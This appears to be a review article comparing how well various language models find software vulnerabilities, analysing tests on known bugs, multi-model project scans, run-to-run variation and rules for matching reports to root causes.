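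With whole files, Opus and Qwen succeeded on different bugs. Qwen mentioned the OpenBSD function in all eight of its runs, and Opus in none of its eight. On FreeBSD, Opus mentioned the right function in seven runs and Qwen in one. Chance alone would rarely produce such splits. If the two models had been equally likely to mention the OpenBSD function, all eight successes would have come from one model only about once in 6,400 tests. A split at least as lopsided as the FreeBSD one would happen about once in 100 tests.

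This is the clearest reversal in the tests on the Mythos bugs, but someone who read only the headline finding would have got little use from either model. Only one of Qwen's eight OpenBSD runs put the right function first, and Opus reached the right FreeBSD function only after correcting a wrong answer. Semgrep also grouped the models as flagship and open-source, which isn't a ranking by size.

The gap nearly disappeared when the models saw only the faulty function. Both mentioned the OpenBSD function eight times, and on FreeBSD the counts were eight and seven. So Opus and Qwen seem to differ mainly in what they pick out of a long file, and much less in what they can understand once they are looking at it. Such a pair could be useful together even if neither understands anything the other can't.

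Semgrep's results also suggest that AISLE's hint about wraparound may have made a large difference. The models mentioned wraparound in only 4 of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD function, although they found the missing check and the bad pointer in most runs. Semgrep exaggerates when it says that AISLE gave its models a precise description of how the vulnerability works, because the prompt told them to consider wraparound without saying what was wrong. But the hint did direct them to the part of the flaw they were most likely to overlook.

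Semgrep's headline claim that none of the models found the flaws without extremely revealing hints depends on strict marking. Opus and GPT-5.4 named the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism in all eight single-function runs, but didn't get full marks because they didn't identify how large the overflow could be. The marking was also too generous to one DeepSeek run on OpenBSD, which counted as complete because it mentioned all three parts of the flaw, even though its answer concluded that the code was safe.

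#### Letting the model divide the file

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* started from whole files and got much better results. Vidoc, which also sells a bug-finding product, had each model plan how to split a file into pieces. It then ran a separate agent on each piece, and each agent could read the rest of the project. For FreeBSD, the plan had 42 pieces, and the flaw was in the 30th. The models narrowed the search within the file, but Vidoc had chosen the file.

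Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had three runs on flaws from five projects. Both models found the FreeBSD and Botan flaws in every run. Botan is a cryptography library, and the flaw meant it could accept a forged certificate whose name and key identifier matched those of a trusted one. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never found it.

Opus found this flaw in all three runs here after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so the harness evidently made a large difference. GPT-5.4 did worse here than when Semgrep gave it the right function alone, which it had named every time. It may have divided the file badly, since each model made its own plan, or Vidoc may have required a fuller explanation than Semgrep did.

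Neither model fully found the remaining flaws, which were in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. In the best wolfSSL run, the model flagged a missing check in the right place but described the problem as the length of a hash (a short digest of a message). The real flaw was that the code accepted a type of hash that didn't suit the key.

Vidoc's results are also consistent with nested ability, because Opus matched GPT-5.4 on four flaws and beat it on the fifth. Even that one difference could be due to chance, because if the two models were equally good, all three successes in the six runs would go to the same model one time in ten. Vidoc doesn't say how many false reports there were either, and running a separate agent on each of 42 pieces creates many chances for them.

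### A blind test on nine bugs

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", used more bugs and gave fewer hints. It tested models on nine flaws that Anthropic credited Mythos with finding. Each project was restored to its state just before the repair, and its history was removed so that the models couldn't look up the repair there, although they still had internet access. The models got the name of the affected file and some basic tools, and they could read the rest of the project. All nine flaws probably became public too late to be in any model's training data.

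Several models could identify all nine bugs when the author pointed them at the flaw and told them what to look for. Without that help, GPT-5.5 and MiMo, a cheap Chinese model, each found four. This contrast best supports the objection to AISLE's tests, because it covers more than two bugs and the models had the right file even without help. Giving the models more elaborate agent software didn't improve their results.

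In June the author added Google's Gemma 4 models. The mixture-of-experts version, a small open model, also found four of the nine bugs, with no false reports. One was a hard bug that only Opus had found until then. Other larger models, including GPT-5.5, had missed it in their single runs.

But Gemma got extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing. It found the hard bug in one of the extra attempts, so the other models might have found it too with a second try. The author recognised this and planned to repeat the test with several attempts for each model.

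The totals are also less reliable than they look on a leaderboard. GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first with two out of four, but it used up its $100 budget before it could attempt the other five bugs. If the nine bugs are a fair sample of similar ones, a score of four out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 73%. They may not be a fair sample, because the author used Opus 4.7 to check that each bug was understandable before including it. This could favour Opus and would exclude any bug it couldn't follow.

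### AISLE's reply: scan every file

Fort, in *System Over Model*, answered the objection by scanning every file, so nobody had to choose where to look. AISLE's nano-analyzer is a deliberately simple program that handles each file separately. A cheap model first summarizes what the file does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the program asks for bugs and gives examples of common memory errors in C and C++. The model then reviews each finding several times, and can search the project for evidence, before the program uses a final request to decide whether to keep it. By default, every step uses GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range.

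AISLE tried the scanner with six models on the FreeBSD file that contains the Mythos flaw, which is 1,653 lines long. It also tried the repaired file, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE had discovered earlier, and a FreeBSD memory bug that the scanner itself had turned up. These are the numbers of correct runs:

| Model | Mythos flaw | Same file, repaired | Newly found FreeBSD bug | OpenSSL flaw |
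|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b had reported the repaired function as vulnerable in all three earlier runs and now got it right every time, so the repeated reviews probably help. But the test was narrow, because a run on the repaired file counted as correct if the model reported nothing related to the Mythos flaw, even if it raised a different false alarm.

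GPT-5.4, the most expensive of the six models and the top of the three OpenAI tiers tested, was right in every run. The table therefore doesn't support Fort's conclusion that no model is best at everything and that each has different blind spots. The differences among the other five models are mostly a single run out of three.

The scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel is better evidence. The scanner went through about 35,000 files in ten hours, and hundreds of findings remained after its own review. AISLE sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely, with help from other coding assistants. Several were real, including two bugs in the same network file-sharing code as the Mythos flaw and a memory bug about 26 years old. The FreeBSD maintainer Rick Macklem confirmed at least one of the two file-sharing bugs, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing the severity of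 the memory bug. AISLE spent less than $100 in total on this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests in the table.

So a small model can find new bugs in a very large project for very little money, without anyone pointing it at the right file. That answers part of the objection, but much of the difficulty has moved to the later step of deciding which findings deserve attention. Nobody reported how many of the hundreds of findings were real, and the coding assistants that helped with that step may have been much stronger than the model that did the scanning.

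Fort argues that because the scanner treats every file alike, it would find the Mythos flaw just as well when scanning any folder that contained it. That is true of the scanning step. But to count as a discovery, the finding would also have had to rank among the 30 or 40 that AISLE examined out of hundreds, and the single-file test did not measure how it would rank.

AISLE also tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL flaws that its full product had found, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful. The table shows the one it detected most reliably. Fort expects the approach to miss many complex logical bugs, and doesn't claim that it found the OpenBSD wraparound flaw again, which was the hard case in the original tests. The reply is therefore convincing for simple memory errors, but leaves open whether the scanner can find subtler ones.

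### Eleven older models on three kinds of code

Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis (2026), in *Large language models for vulnerability detection*, used far more examples and had no product to sell. Kouliaridis and Karopoulos work at the European Commission's research centre, and Kambourakis is at the University of the Aegean. They compared 11 models, all now old, on short samples of code from Android apps, blockchain contracts and internet-connected devices (IoT).

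Only two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, tried all four sets of samples. They had to state whether each sample was vulnerable, and then which kind of vulnerability it had:

| Samples | Flagged: Qwen 2.5 | Flagged: Llama 3.3 | Right kind: Qwen 2.5 | Right kind: Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,750 Android fragments | 20% | 35% | 23% | 22% |
| 100 Android samples | 100% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
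| 4,285 contract files | 97% | 99% | 56% | 86% |
| 66,699 IoT samples | 67% | 95% | 24% | 17% |

Llama flagged at least as many samples as Qwen in every set, which may simply be because it calls more code vulnerable. That would not easily explain the right-hand columns, where Llama was much better at naming the flaw in blockchain contracts and Qwen was better on IoT code. With this many samples, neither difference is due to chance. However, the IoT labels came from automatic scanners, so a model may score well there by agreeing with a scanner's mistakes.

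The other nine models were tested only on the 100 Android samples, ten for each of ten kinds of vulnerability. Code Llama, with 7 billion parameters, detected 81, while GPT-4 detected 67 and Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, detected 30. But every sample was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" could have scored very well. The test did not measure false alarms, and Code Llama's false alarm rate would have been more interesting than its detection count.

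The scores for each kind of flaw show differences that the totals don't. Code Llama, the smaller model, did at least as well as Llama 2 on all ten kinds, so its abilities seem to include Llama 2's. Zephyr Beta, another model with 7 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4 on some kinds and worse on others. GPT-4 detected all ten samples with poor handling of passwords and keys and all ten with weak privacy controls, while Zephyr Beta detected none of either. But Zephyr Beta detected all ten samples with insecure communication, and GPT-4 detected only five.

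Some of this may come from the scoring. Zephyr Beta detected none of the password and key flaws but suggested valid improvements for eight of those samples, so the detection score may partly reflect how a model words its answer. The two newer models flagged all 100 samples, but their prompt listed the ten possible kinds of flaw, while the nine older models were asked only a general question about security issues. Kouliaridis and colleagues mention this difference in prompts as one possible reason for the improvement.

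### How much known bugs can settle

A test on known bugs can establish a reversal on those bugs if it repeats the runs often enough. Semgrep did this for Opus and Qwen with eight runs per model. Most of the other tests used three runs or fewer, which is too few to distinguish a real difference from the chance variation between runs that later sections measure. The tests by AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc also all included the same two bugs, from FreeBSD and OpenBSD, so agreement among their results on those bugs is much weaker evidence than it seems.

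The tests by Semgrep, Vidoc and the blog used only flaws that Mythos had found, so Mythos would get full marks whatever its real ability. The tests could reveal differences among the other models, but no number of runs could have shown a smaller model finding a bug that Mythos missed. AISLE's new FreeBSD bugs don't show this either, because nobody has reported running Mythos on the same files and finding nothing.

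This design also can't measure discovery rates in large projects. Those projects contain many bugs that aren't on any list, and a real search has to check thousands of sound files for each faulty one. A list can be hard for every model even if it wasn't chosen for its link to Mythos. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?*, for example, all five finders missed 19 of 27 access-control flaws.

Semgrep and Vidoc, like AISLE, reached conclusions that suit their businesses. Semgrep sells scanners that follow fixed rules, and recommended using such a scanner to choose the code before a model reads it. Vidoc found that public models were good enough and that the hard part was checking and prioritising their reports, which is what its product does. All three companies may be right, and each published some results that didn't suit its argument. Their raw results are more useful than their headlines. On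 the Mythos bugs, those results include one well-supported reversal between two models, in how often each picked the right function out of a long file.

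## Scans of whole projects by several models

Scanning a real project for unknown bugs avoids the limits of a list drawn from Mythos's finds, because the list is made up of the confirmed bugs from all the models. Two studies from autumn 2026 did this, and their results look very different. The share of bugs that only one model found was 14% in one study and 83% in the other. A third study counted the problems that four models reported in two web applications.

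### Twenty-four models on one codebase

The largest of these studies is the Conduit scan by Galea Curmi and Wilde, published in October 2026. The models may have seen Conduit's public source code in training, but its vulnerabilities weren't public when the scans ran, so no model could repeat a published report about them. All the models scanned the same version of the code through DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs. They also had the same long prompt, with a list of about 27 kinds of vulnerability and an instruction to look for existing protections before reporting anything.

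A report had to go through several steps before it counted as a confirmed root cause:

1. The model rereads its own finding in a separate session and drops it if it no longer believes it.
2. The researchers split any report that bundles several problems into single claims.
3. A search by file, line, title and description looks for root causes already on the list that might match. A separate pass then assigns the claim to one of them or proposes a new one.
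4. A model from a different family reads the source code and tries to refute each new root cause.
5. A new root cause joins the list only if a test program reproduces it on an isolated copy of the software.
6. Each run gets at most one credit per root cause, however many of its reports describe it.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also checked the whole list for root causes that they had wrongly merged or split, which makes their counts far more reliable than raw totals. However, models did much of the reviewing, and Conduit's maintainers might consider some of these flaws a tolerable risk or already block them with protections outside the code. Reports from the same pipeline on other software have led to entries in the CVE catalogue, including one for the widely used library Axios, so the pipeline can find flaws that matter to outsiders.

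### Size and the number of bugs found

The table shows averages over two runs for seven of the 24 models. The cost of a run is the published cost per vulnerability multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities.

| Model | Agent program | Cost of a run | Vulnerabilities | Of these, critical or high | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | $105 | 121 | 57 | 191 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | $12 | 105.5 | 60.5 | 47.5 |
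| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | mini-SWE-agent | $36 | 96 | 49.5 | 101 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | $83 | 95 | 53.5 | 74 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | $103 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| Muse Glimmer (30 billion) | mini-SWE-agent | $13 | 55.5 | 31 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | mini-SWE-agent | $0.22 | 21 | 11 | 1.5 |

The three models with stated sizes are nearly equally large and ran in the same agent program, but they range from near the top to near the bottom of the full ranking. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 11.5, did worse than Gemma.

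OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of Luna and Sol, but a Luna run cost about a seventh as much as a Sol run. Both ran in Codex with the same reasoning setting, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons in the study. Luna's lead of about ten vulnerabilities is no bigger than the difference between Sol's two runs, so it's safer to treat them as equal. Qwen's lead over Opus 5 is also uncertain, because Opus's better run found 86 vulnerabilities, Qwen's worse run found 84, and the two models used different agent programs.

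Among models from the same maker, the larger one sometimes found more vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 found 121 per run and its Flash version found 93.5, although the two again ran in different agent programs. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 58, between the 69 and 50 found by two versions of V4 Pro. Qwen 3.7 Max, a top-tier model from an earlier generation, found only 54, far fewer than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8. A model's generation therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size.

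The last column suggests that these models have different strengths, so their ranking depends on which kind of bug the user wants to find. Sol found over 50% more ordinary bugs than Luna, but no more vulnerabilities. Opus 5 found nearly three times as many ordinary bugs as Luna, but fewer vulnerabilities. Every model was told to report both kinds, and the researchers used one rule to separate them afterwards, so differences in labelling shouldn't explain these results.

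Galea Curmi and Wilde also sorted the vulnerabilities into classes:

| Class | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Getting around the gateway's safety or policy rules | 68 |
| Making the gateway contact the wrong host | 55 |
| Overloading or crashing the service | 33 |
| Exposed passwords, keys and other secrets | 29 |
| Faulty login or permission checks | 25 |
| All other classes | 55 |

They report that the mix of bugs differed from model to model, and that no model covered every class well. But the published counts combine all the models, so readers can't tell which model is good at which class.

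### What the other models added

With two runs per model, GLM-5.3 found the most vulnerabilities, 160 of the 265 (60.4%). Of the 265, 38 (14.3%) were found by only one model. That share was much higher for ordinary bugs, at 181 of 511 (35%). One likely reason is that a few models, such as GLM-5.3 and Opus 5, reported many ordinary bugs while most of the others reported few.

Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that models complement each other and that full coverage requires a combination of them. The first claim is plausible, but these figures don't prove it. The other 23 models found 105 vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 missed, but they had 46 runs and GLM-5.3 had only two. With 46 more runs, GLM-5.3 would have found some of the 105, but nobody knows how many. The study does show that two runs of the best model are not enough for full coverage. The researchers recommend both repeating runs and mixing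 models, but their data can't separate the benefits of the two.

The 14% share of Conduit bugs that only one model found is not evidence of special strengths either, because finders with identical abilities could produce the same share. If 24 finders were identical, they would all have the same chance of finding any given bug. If that chance averaged 25% across bugs, with many bugs almost out of reach (a beta distribution with parameters ½ and 1½), 14% of the bugs they discovered between them would have only one finder. The real models plainly do differ, since their two-run totals range from 17 to 160, but the 14% share could arise without such differences.

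All of these results also come from a single codebase. A scanner had already chosen the files, so a model unusually good at choosing where to look had little chance to use that skill.

### Echo's three models

Echo, which sells security-hardened software, compared three current models on three widely used open-source projects. It announced the results in a press release on IT Business Net, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and all three used the same bug-hunting framework. Echo concluded that one model isn't enough, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a product that runs several models on the same code.

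Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes the projects as two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, which Echo hasn't named because it is still reporting the flaws to their maintainers. The models produced 446 findings. Removing repeats, false reports, problems that an attacker couldn't reach and behaviour that the documentation already described left 121 distinct issues:

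| Models that reported the issue | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 83% |
| Two | 20 | 17% |
| All three | 1 | 1% |

Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the most on one project. The bug hunt cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 still found validated issues that Mythos missed, and it is the smaller of the two models if price reflects size.

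But Mythos had only one chance to find them, because each model ran once per project, according to Smith (2026), who interviewed Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie for *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*. This makes the headline split much less informative than it looks. Suppose the three projects contained 288 issues, and each model had an independent one-in-six chance of reporting each one. On average, 100 issues would be reported by exactly one model, 20 by two, and 1.3 by all three. This is almost exactly Echo's result, even though the three models in this example are interchangeable.

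Chance is probably not the whole explanation, though. If it were, two runs of the same model would have to share only about 9% of their combined finds. On Conduit, two runs of GLM-5.3 shared 51%, and two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol shared 58%. Echo used a different harness and different projects, so its runs may have varied more. Running each model a second time would have tested this and cost about $355, the same as the first time.

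Models in the study missed one bug for different reasons. The JavaScript package creates archive files and normally treats a certain kind of bad input as a warning, but in one place the error bypasses the application's error handling and stops the whole program. Only Mythos found this bug. Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for another kind of attack. GLM-5.3 might well have found the bug in another run if it had opened the right file. GPT-5.6 Sol's miss looks more like a blind spot, although it might also have looked for something else in another run.

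### SRLabs' two applications

The security firm SRLabs wanted to know whether clients who won't send their code to a cloud service could use a model on a laptop instead. Nohl, in *Beyond Fable*, reports a comparison of two small local models with two large ones. One application was a financial dashboard with about 150 source files, and the other was a voting website with about 85. These are the numbers of problems that each model reported:

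| Model | Active parameters | Financial dashboard | Voting website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | not stated | 49 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 49 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated | 43 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.8 billion | 17 | not tested |

GLM-5 reported more problems than Claude on the dashboard and fewer on the voting site. Nohl takes this as proof that a model's strength depends on the kind of software. That may be true, but two applications are a small sample, and the counts include false reports. The models also had different instructions. Claude chose which files to read, while Qwen and Gemma received narrow tasks with exact file names, which a Claude model had prepared from a list of the project's files. Qwen's high totals therefore reflect that planning as well as Qwen's own ability.

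GLM-5 traced customers' bank identifiers from a server's reply into a log and then into another request. Claude missed this exposure. Qwen also missed it, because its tasks had put the relevant files into separate steps. Claude noticed that the dashboard's server didn't restrict access to its pages, which is easier to see from the design as a whole than from any single file. On the voting site, GLM-5 and Qwen both found that people could see ballot results without logging in, but GLM-5 rated the problem critical and Qwen rated it low.

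Gemma, the weakest model by count, is credited with three genuine findings that no other model made at first. One was a set of permission checks that a developer had switched off in five parts of the dashboard. Claude and GLM-5, both much larger than Gemma, missed all three. Qwen missed them too, but Nohl reports that it caught them once SRLabs had corrected the script that chose its files, so its original miss had nothing to do with its ability to recognise the bugs.

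SRLabs also grouped the findings from both applications into 53 categories, of which only two were caught by all four models. Gemma did not scan the voting site, so all four could only have agreed on categories found in the dashboard.

### When two reports describe the same bug

All these comparisons depend on matching reports to root causes, and a small example shows how far a mistake can distort them. Suppose a larger and a smaller model each report three problems in a program like Conduit:

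| Defect | Larger model's report | Smaller model's report |
|---|---|---|
| No check on the final address | The old route skips validation | Redirects can lead to internal machines |
| Secret key written to a log | The key appears in the log | The key appears in the log |
| No limit on the size of a request | The parser can run out of memory | The upload route accepts files of any size |

The two models have found the same three defects, so their overlap is 1. But someone who compares only the wording and location of the reports would probably match the second pair and miss the other two. They would then count five bugs, four of them (80%) found by only one model, and calculate an overlap of 0.2. The smaller model would wrongly appear to add two new bugs.

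Merging all reports about one function would be the opposite mistake, because one function can contain two defects that need separate repairs. Galea Curmi and Wilde use a "one-fix rule", which apparently means that reports belong together if a single repair would resolve them. This test is sensible, but its result depends on which repair the reviewer has in mind. One check just before Conduit sends a request would fix every variant of its address problem, but a maintainer who patched the old route, the field names and the redirects separately might reasonably count three bugs.

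Other studies use different rules to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which compares repeated scans, treats additional reports that match no known flaw as the same only if they agree on the type of vulnerability, the file and the line. This rule is easy to automate, but it would count two reports of one cause as separate flaws if they pointed to different lines. *ChainVul* (2026) describes each known vulnerability by the statements involved and the conditions that trigger it, and compares reports with that description. This improved the accuracy of the evaluation by about 30%, so the matching rule can affect a result as much as many differences between models.

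A model's total also depends on whether it lists similar problems separately. *AI Models Differ in the Vulnerabilities They Find!*, a short note from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes one scan of the same software by each of three models, which reported 15, 13 and 13 problems. The first model's total was higher partly because it listed similar problems separately for each place or path where they occurred. In SRLabs' comparison, GLM-5 originally reported 54 problems on the dashboard, five more than Qwen, but merging GLM-5's duplicates made their totals equal.

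### Why one study finds 14% and another 83%

The Conduit and Echo studies differ in almost every respect that affects the share of single-model bugs:

| | Conduit | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 24 | 3 |
| Runs of each model | 2 | 1 per project |
| Matching | By root cause, with an audit of the whole list | Repeated reports removed, rule not stated in the announcement |
| Checking | Test program for every new root cause | Test program for the 55 issues that models rated high or critical |
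| Bugs that only one model found | 14% | 83% |

The share of bugs that only one model finds depends heavily on the number of models. When one model finds a bug, 23 others could also find it in the first study, but only two others could in the second. In the example of identical finders, 14% of the bugs have a single finder when there are 24 finders, and 52% do when there are three. Much of the gap between the studies would therefore exist even if they had used the same models, code and methods.

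Fewer runs further raise the share of bugs that only one model finds. On Conduit, one run found 70 of the 265 vulnerabilities on average, and a model's two runs together found about 93. Some bugs that two models can both find will look unique to one of them because the other happened to miss them, which is more likely when each model has only one run.

The effect of matching is harder to estimate. If Echo missed some cases where two models described the same cause differently, its 83% figure is too high. The Conduit study's figure could be too low if its one-fix rule merged too many findings.

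Incomplete checking usually also raises the share of issues that only one model reports, because false reports are often peculiar to one model. Suppose three models all find the same 20 real bugs, and each also makes ten false reports of its own. Before checking, 30 of the 50 issues (60%) come from only one model. Perfect checking would remove all 30, and the share would fall to zero. Smith reports that of the 55 Echo issues that models had rated high or critical, 13 didn't work at all, 11 did less damage than claimed, and 31 kept their rating. The other 66 issues apparently had no such test, so the 121 must include some false reports, and the share of single-model issues among the real ones is unknown. GLM-5.3, one of the three models compared, also wrote the test programs for all the models' findings. If it was better at confirming bugs that it understood, the tests could have favoured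 its own findings.

Models can also share false reports, and removing these reduces the agreement between them. Echo's three models initially agreed on eight findings, but only one survived the filtering. Japan AISI suggests that users of several models look first at the problems on which the models agree, which on Echo's projects would have meant starting with those eight. Eight findings is a small sample, and Echo may have filtered out some real problems because the documentation already described them. But the models in AISLE's tests also made the same mistake about the repaired FreeBSD function, so agreement between models is weaker evidence that a bug is real than it might seem.

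## Repeated scans by one model

Two models may report different bugs because they have different strengths, or because each missed bugs that it usually finds. Running each model again helps to tell which, since a single model also reports different bugs from one run to the next. The overlap between two models is evidence of different abilities only if it is lower than the overlap between two runs of the same model.

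### How much one model's runs disagree

Galea Curmi and Wilde measured the overlap between two scans of Conduit by each of 24 models. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. An overlap of J means that one run finds (1 + J) ÷ 2 of the two-run total on average, so a single run found 68 to 91% of the vulnerabilities that a model found in both runs combined. The two weakest models had the lowest and highest overlap, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 0.35 and Gemma 4 at 0.83. The other 22 models were all between 0.41 and 0.62. On average, the second run raised a model's total by a third.

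A few of these pairs weren't exact repeats. Opus 4.8 found 35 vulnerabilities in its first run and 64 in its second, but its reasoning setting had changed between the runs. Qwen 3.8's second run used a different host and a different way of calling tools.

Two runs also give a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities a model has left to find. GLM-5.3's second run found 115, and the first run had already found 82 of them, or 71%. If all the bugs the model could find were equally easy to find, the first run's 127 would be about 71% of the total, so the total would be about 178. The true number is probably higher, because both runs tend to miss the same hard bugs. More runs would therefore probably have added at least 18 vulnerabilities to the 160 that GLM-5.3 found in these two.

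The security company Aikido tested ten models in August 2026 on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, running each model three times. Pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models, according to a summary by the training company PentesterLab (2026).

An academic test lets us work out each model's gain from repeated scans. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. They used five prompts on each plugin, for 20 cases per model, and ran every case three times. The last column below is calculated from their detection rates and how often the three runs agreed, with a range where the published figures fit more than one answer.

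| Model | Found in one run (average) | Same result in all three runs | Found in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% | 75–80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 95% | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 85% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 50% | 55–70% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 50% | 55–65% |

Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in 7 of the 20 cases in each run, but its result changed between runs in half of the cases. After three runs it had overtaken Gemini, which had been 13 points ahead. A ranking based on single runs therefore undervalues models whose results vary a lot. The sample is small, since the 20 cases contain only four different vulnerabilities. The six models made 90 attempts at one of these, a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in other people's browsers, and never found it.

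### Variation when the search is fixed

Runs can differ because the model reads different files or because it judges the same code differently. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research isolated the second cause in *The History Is the Detector* (2026). Their system uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious places in the code, then asks a model whether each one is vulnerable. They ran it ten times with the small model gpt-5-mini on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, and every run judged the same 8,115 places.

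The runs still disagreed. Each reported between 125 and 147 places, and together they reported 243 different places. Of these, 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. On average, a single run covered 55% of the ten-run total, three runs 76% and five runs 86%. A statistical estimate based on how many places appeared only once or twice suggests that more runs would eventually bring the total to about 302. Nobody confirmed that these reports were real vulnerabilities.

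When one run made a finding that another run lacked, the model had looked at the same place in the other run and called it safe 98% of the time. The model judged several places at a time, and its verdicts on a group tended to change together, so ten runs gave less evidence than ten independent runs would.

The fixed first step also limited what repeated runs could find. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, but the rules passed only five of them to the model, so no number of runs would have found the other 16. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four.

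### Snyk's 300 scans

Snyk sells a scanner called Snyk Code, which follows fixed rules and gives the same result every time. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, the company gave ten small JavaScript projects to three Claude models, two of them at two reasoning settings. Each of these five configurations scanned every project five times. With 50 scans by Snyk Code itself, that made 300. Snyk then divided the models' reports into those that matched a list of 44 findings and those that didn't:

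| Model and setting | Reports outside the list | In one run only | In all five runs | Findings on the list | In all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 5 | 0 | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 6 | 1 | 3 | 26 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 36 | 17 | 6 | 35 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 60 | 37 | 5 | 36 | 29 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 54 | 25 | 5 | 36 | 29 |
| Total | 161 | 80 | 22 | 158 | 134 |

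Half of the reports outside the list appeared in only one of the five runs, while 85% of the findings on the list appeared in all five. Snyk concludes that true findings are mostly stable and extra reports are noisy.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because Snyk counted the two groups by different rules. A report matched the list if it named the right type of vulnerability, regardless of where in the project it placed the flaw. Reports outside the list counted as the same finding only if they also gave the same file and line, so a model that reported one extra problem five times, each at a different line, would have added five one-off reports. The instability also varied by model, with the two Opus 4.6 configurations producing only one of the 80 one-off reports.

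The list came from Snyk Code, so Snyk Code scores 100% by definition, as *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* acknowledges. The list can show how consistently a model reports a fixed set of problems and how far the model agrees with Snyk Code. It can't show how many of the real vulnerabilities either of them finds, or whether a report outside the list is false.

A report that appears in every run can still be false. On one project, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection in a function that builds a database command but only prints it, so the report was false. On another project, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that was missing from the list but was probably real.

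Some of the differences between models in this test are too large to be chance. In every run, both Opus 4.6 configurations missed the listed cross-site request forgery flaws, which let another website trigger actions in a user's name. Sonnet 4.6, a lower-tier Anthropic model, found them every time. Sonnet 4.6 High also did at least as well as Opus 4.6 on every other type of vulnerability on the list, so by this measure Opus's abilities are nested within Sonnet's. Sonnet may be reporting minor problems that Opus notices but leaves out, and its many extra reports fit that explanation.

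Sonnet 4.6 High and Opus 4.7 Max instead each seem better at finding some types of flaw than others. Opus found 80% of the listed failures to check an input's type but none of the listed cases of unencrypted communication, and Sonnet's results were the reverse. Each figure comes from five runs on a small number of flaws, so the evidence is only suggestive, though it is stronger than a single scan by each model could give.

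### Comparing models with the baseline

Few studies report both the overlap between different models and the overlap between repeated runs of one model. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) reports both, though for writing security requirements rather than finding bugs. Two runs of the same model had an overlap of 0.40 to 0.60, compared with about 0.22 for different models. Removing invalid requirements raised the overlap to 0.65 to 0.79 for the same model and 0.39 for different models. The models therefore differed by more than the random variation between runs, although invalid requirements had made all the lists look more different than they were.

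Even this comparison can mislead when one model reports much more than the other. On Pillow, gpt-5-mini reported about 134 places per run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported eight. If all eight were among the 134, the overlap would be only 0.06, even though Sonnet had found nothing that gpt-5-mini missed. The share of one model's findings that the other also reports is more informative.

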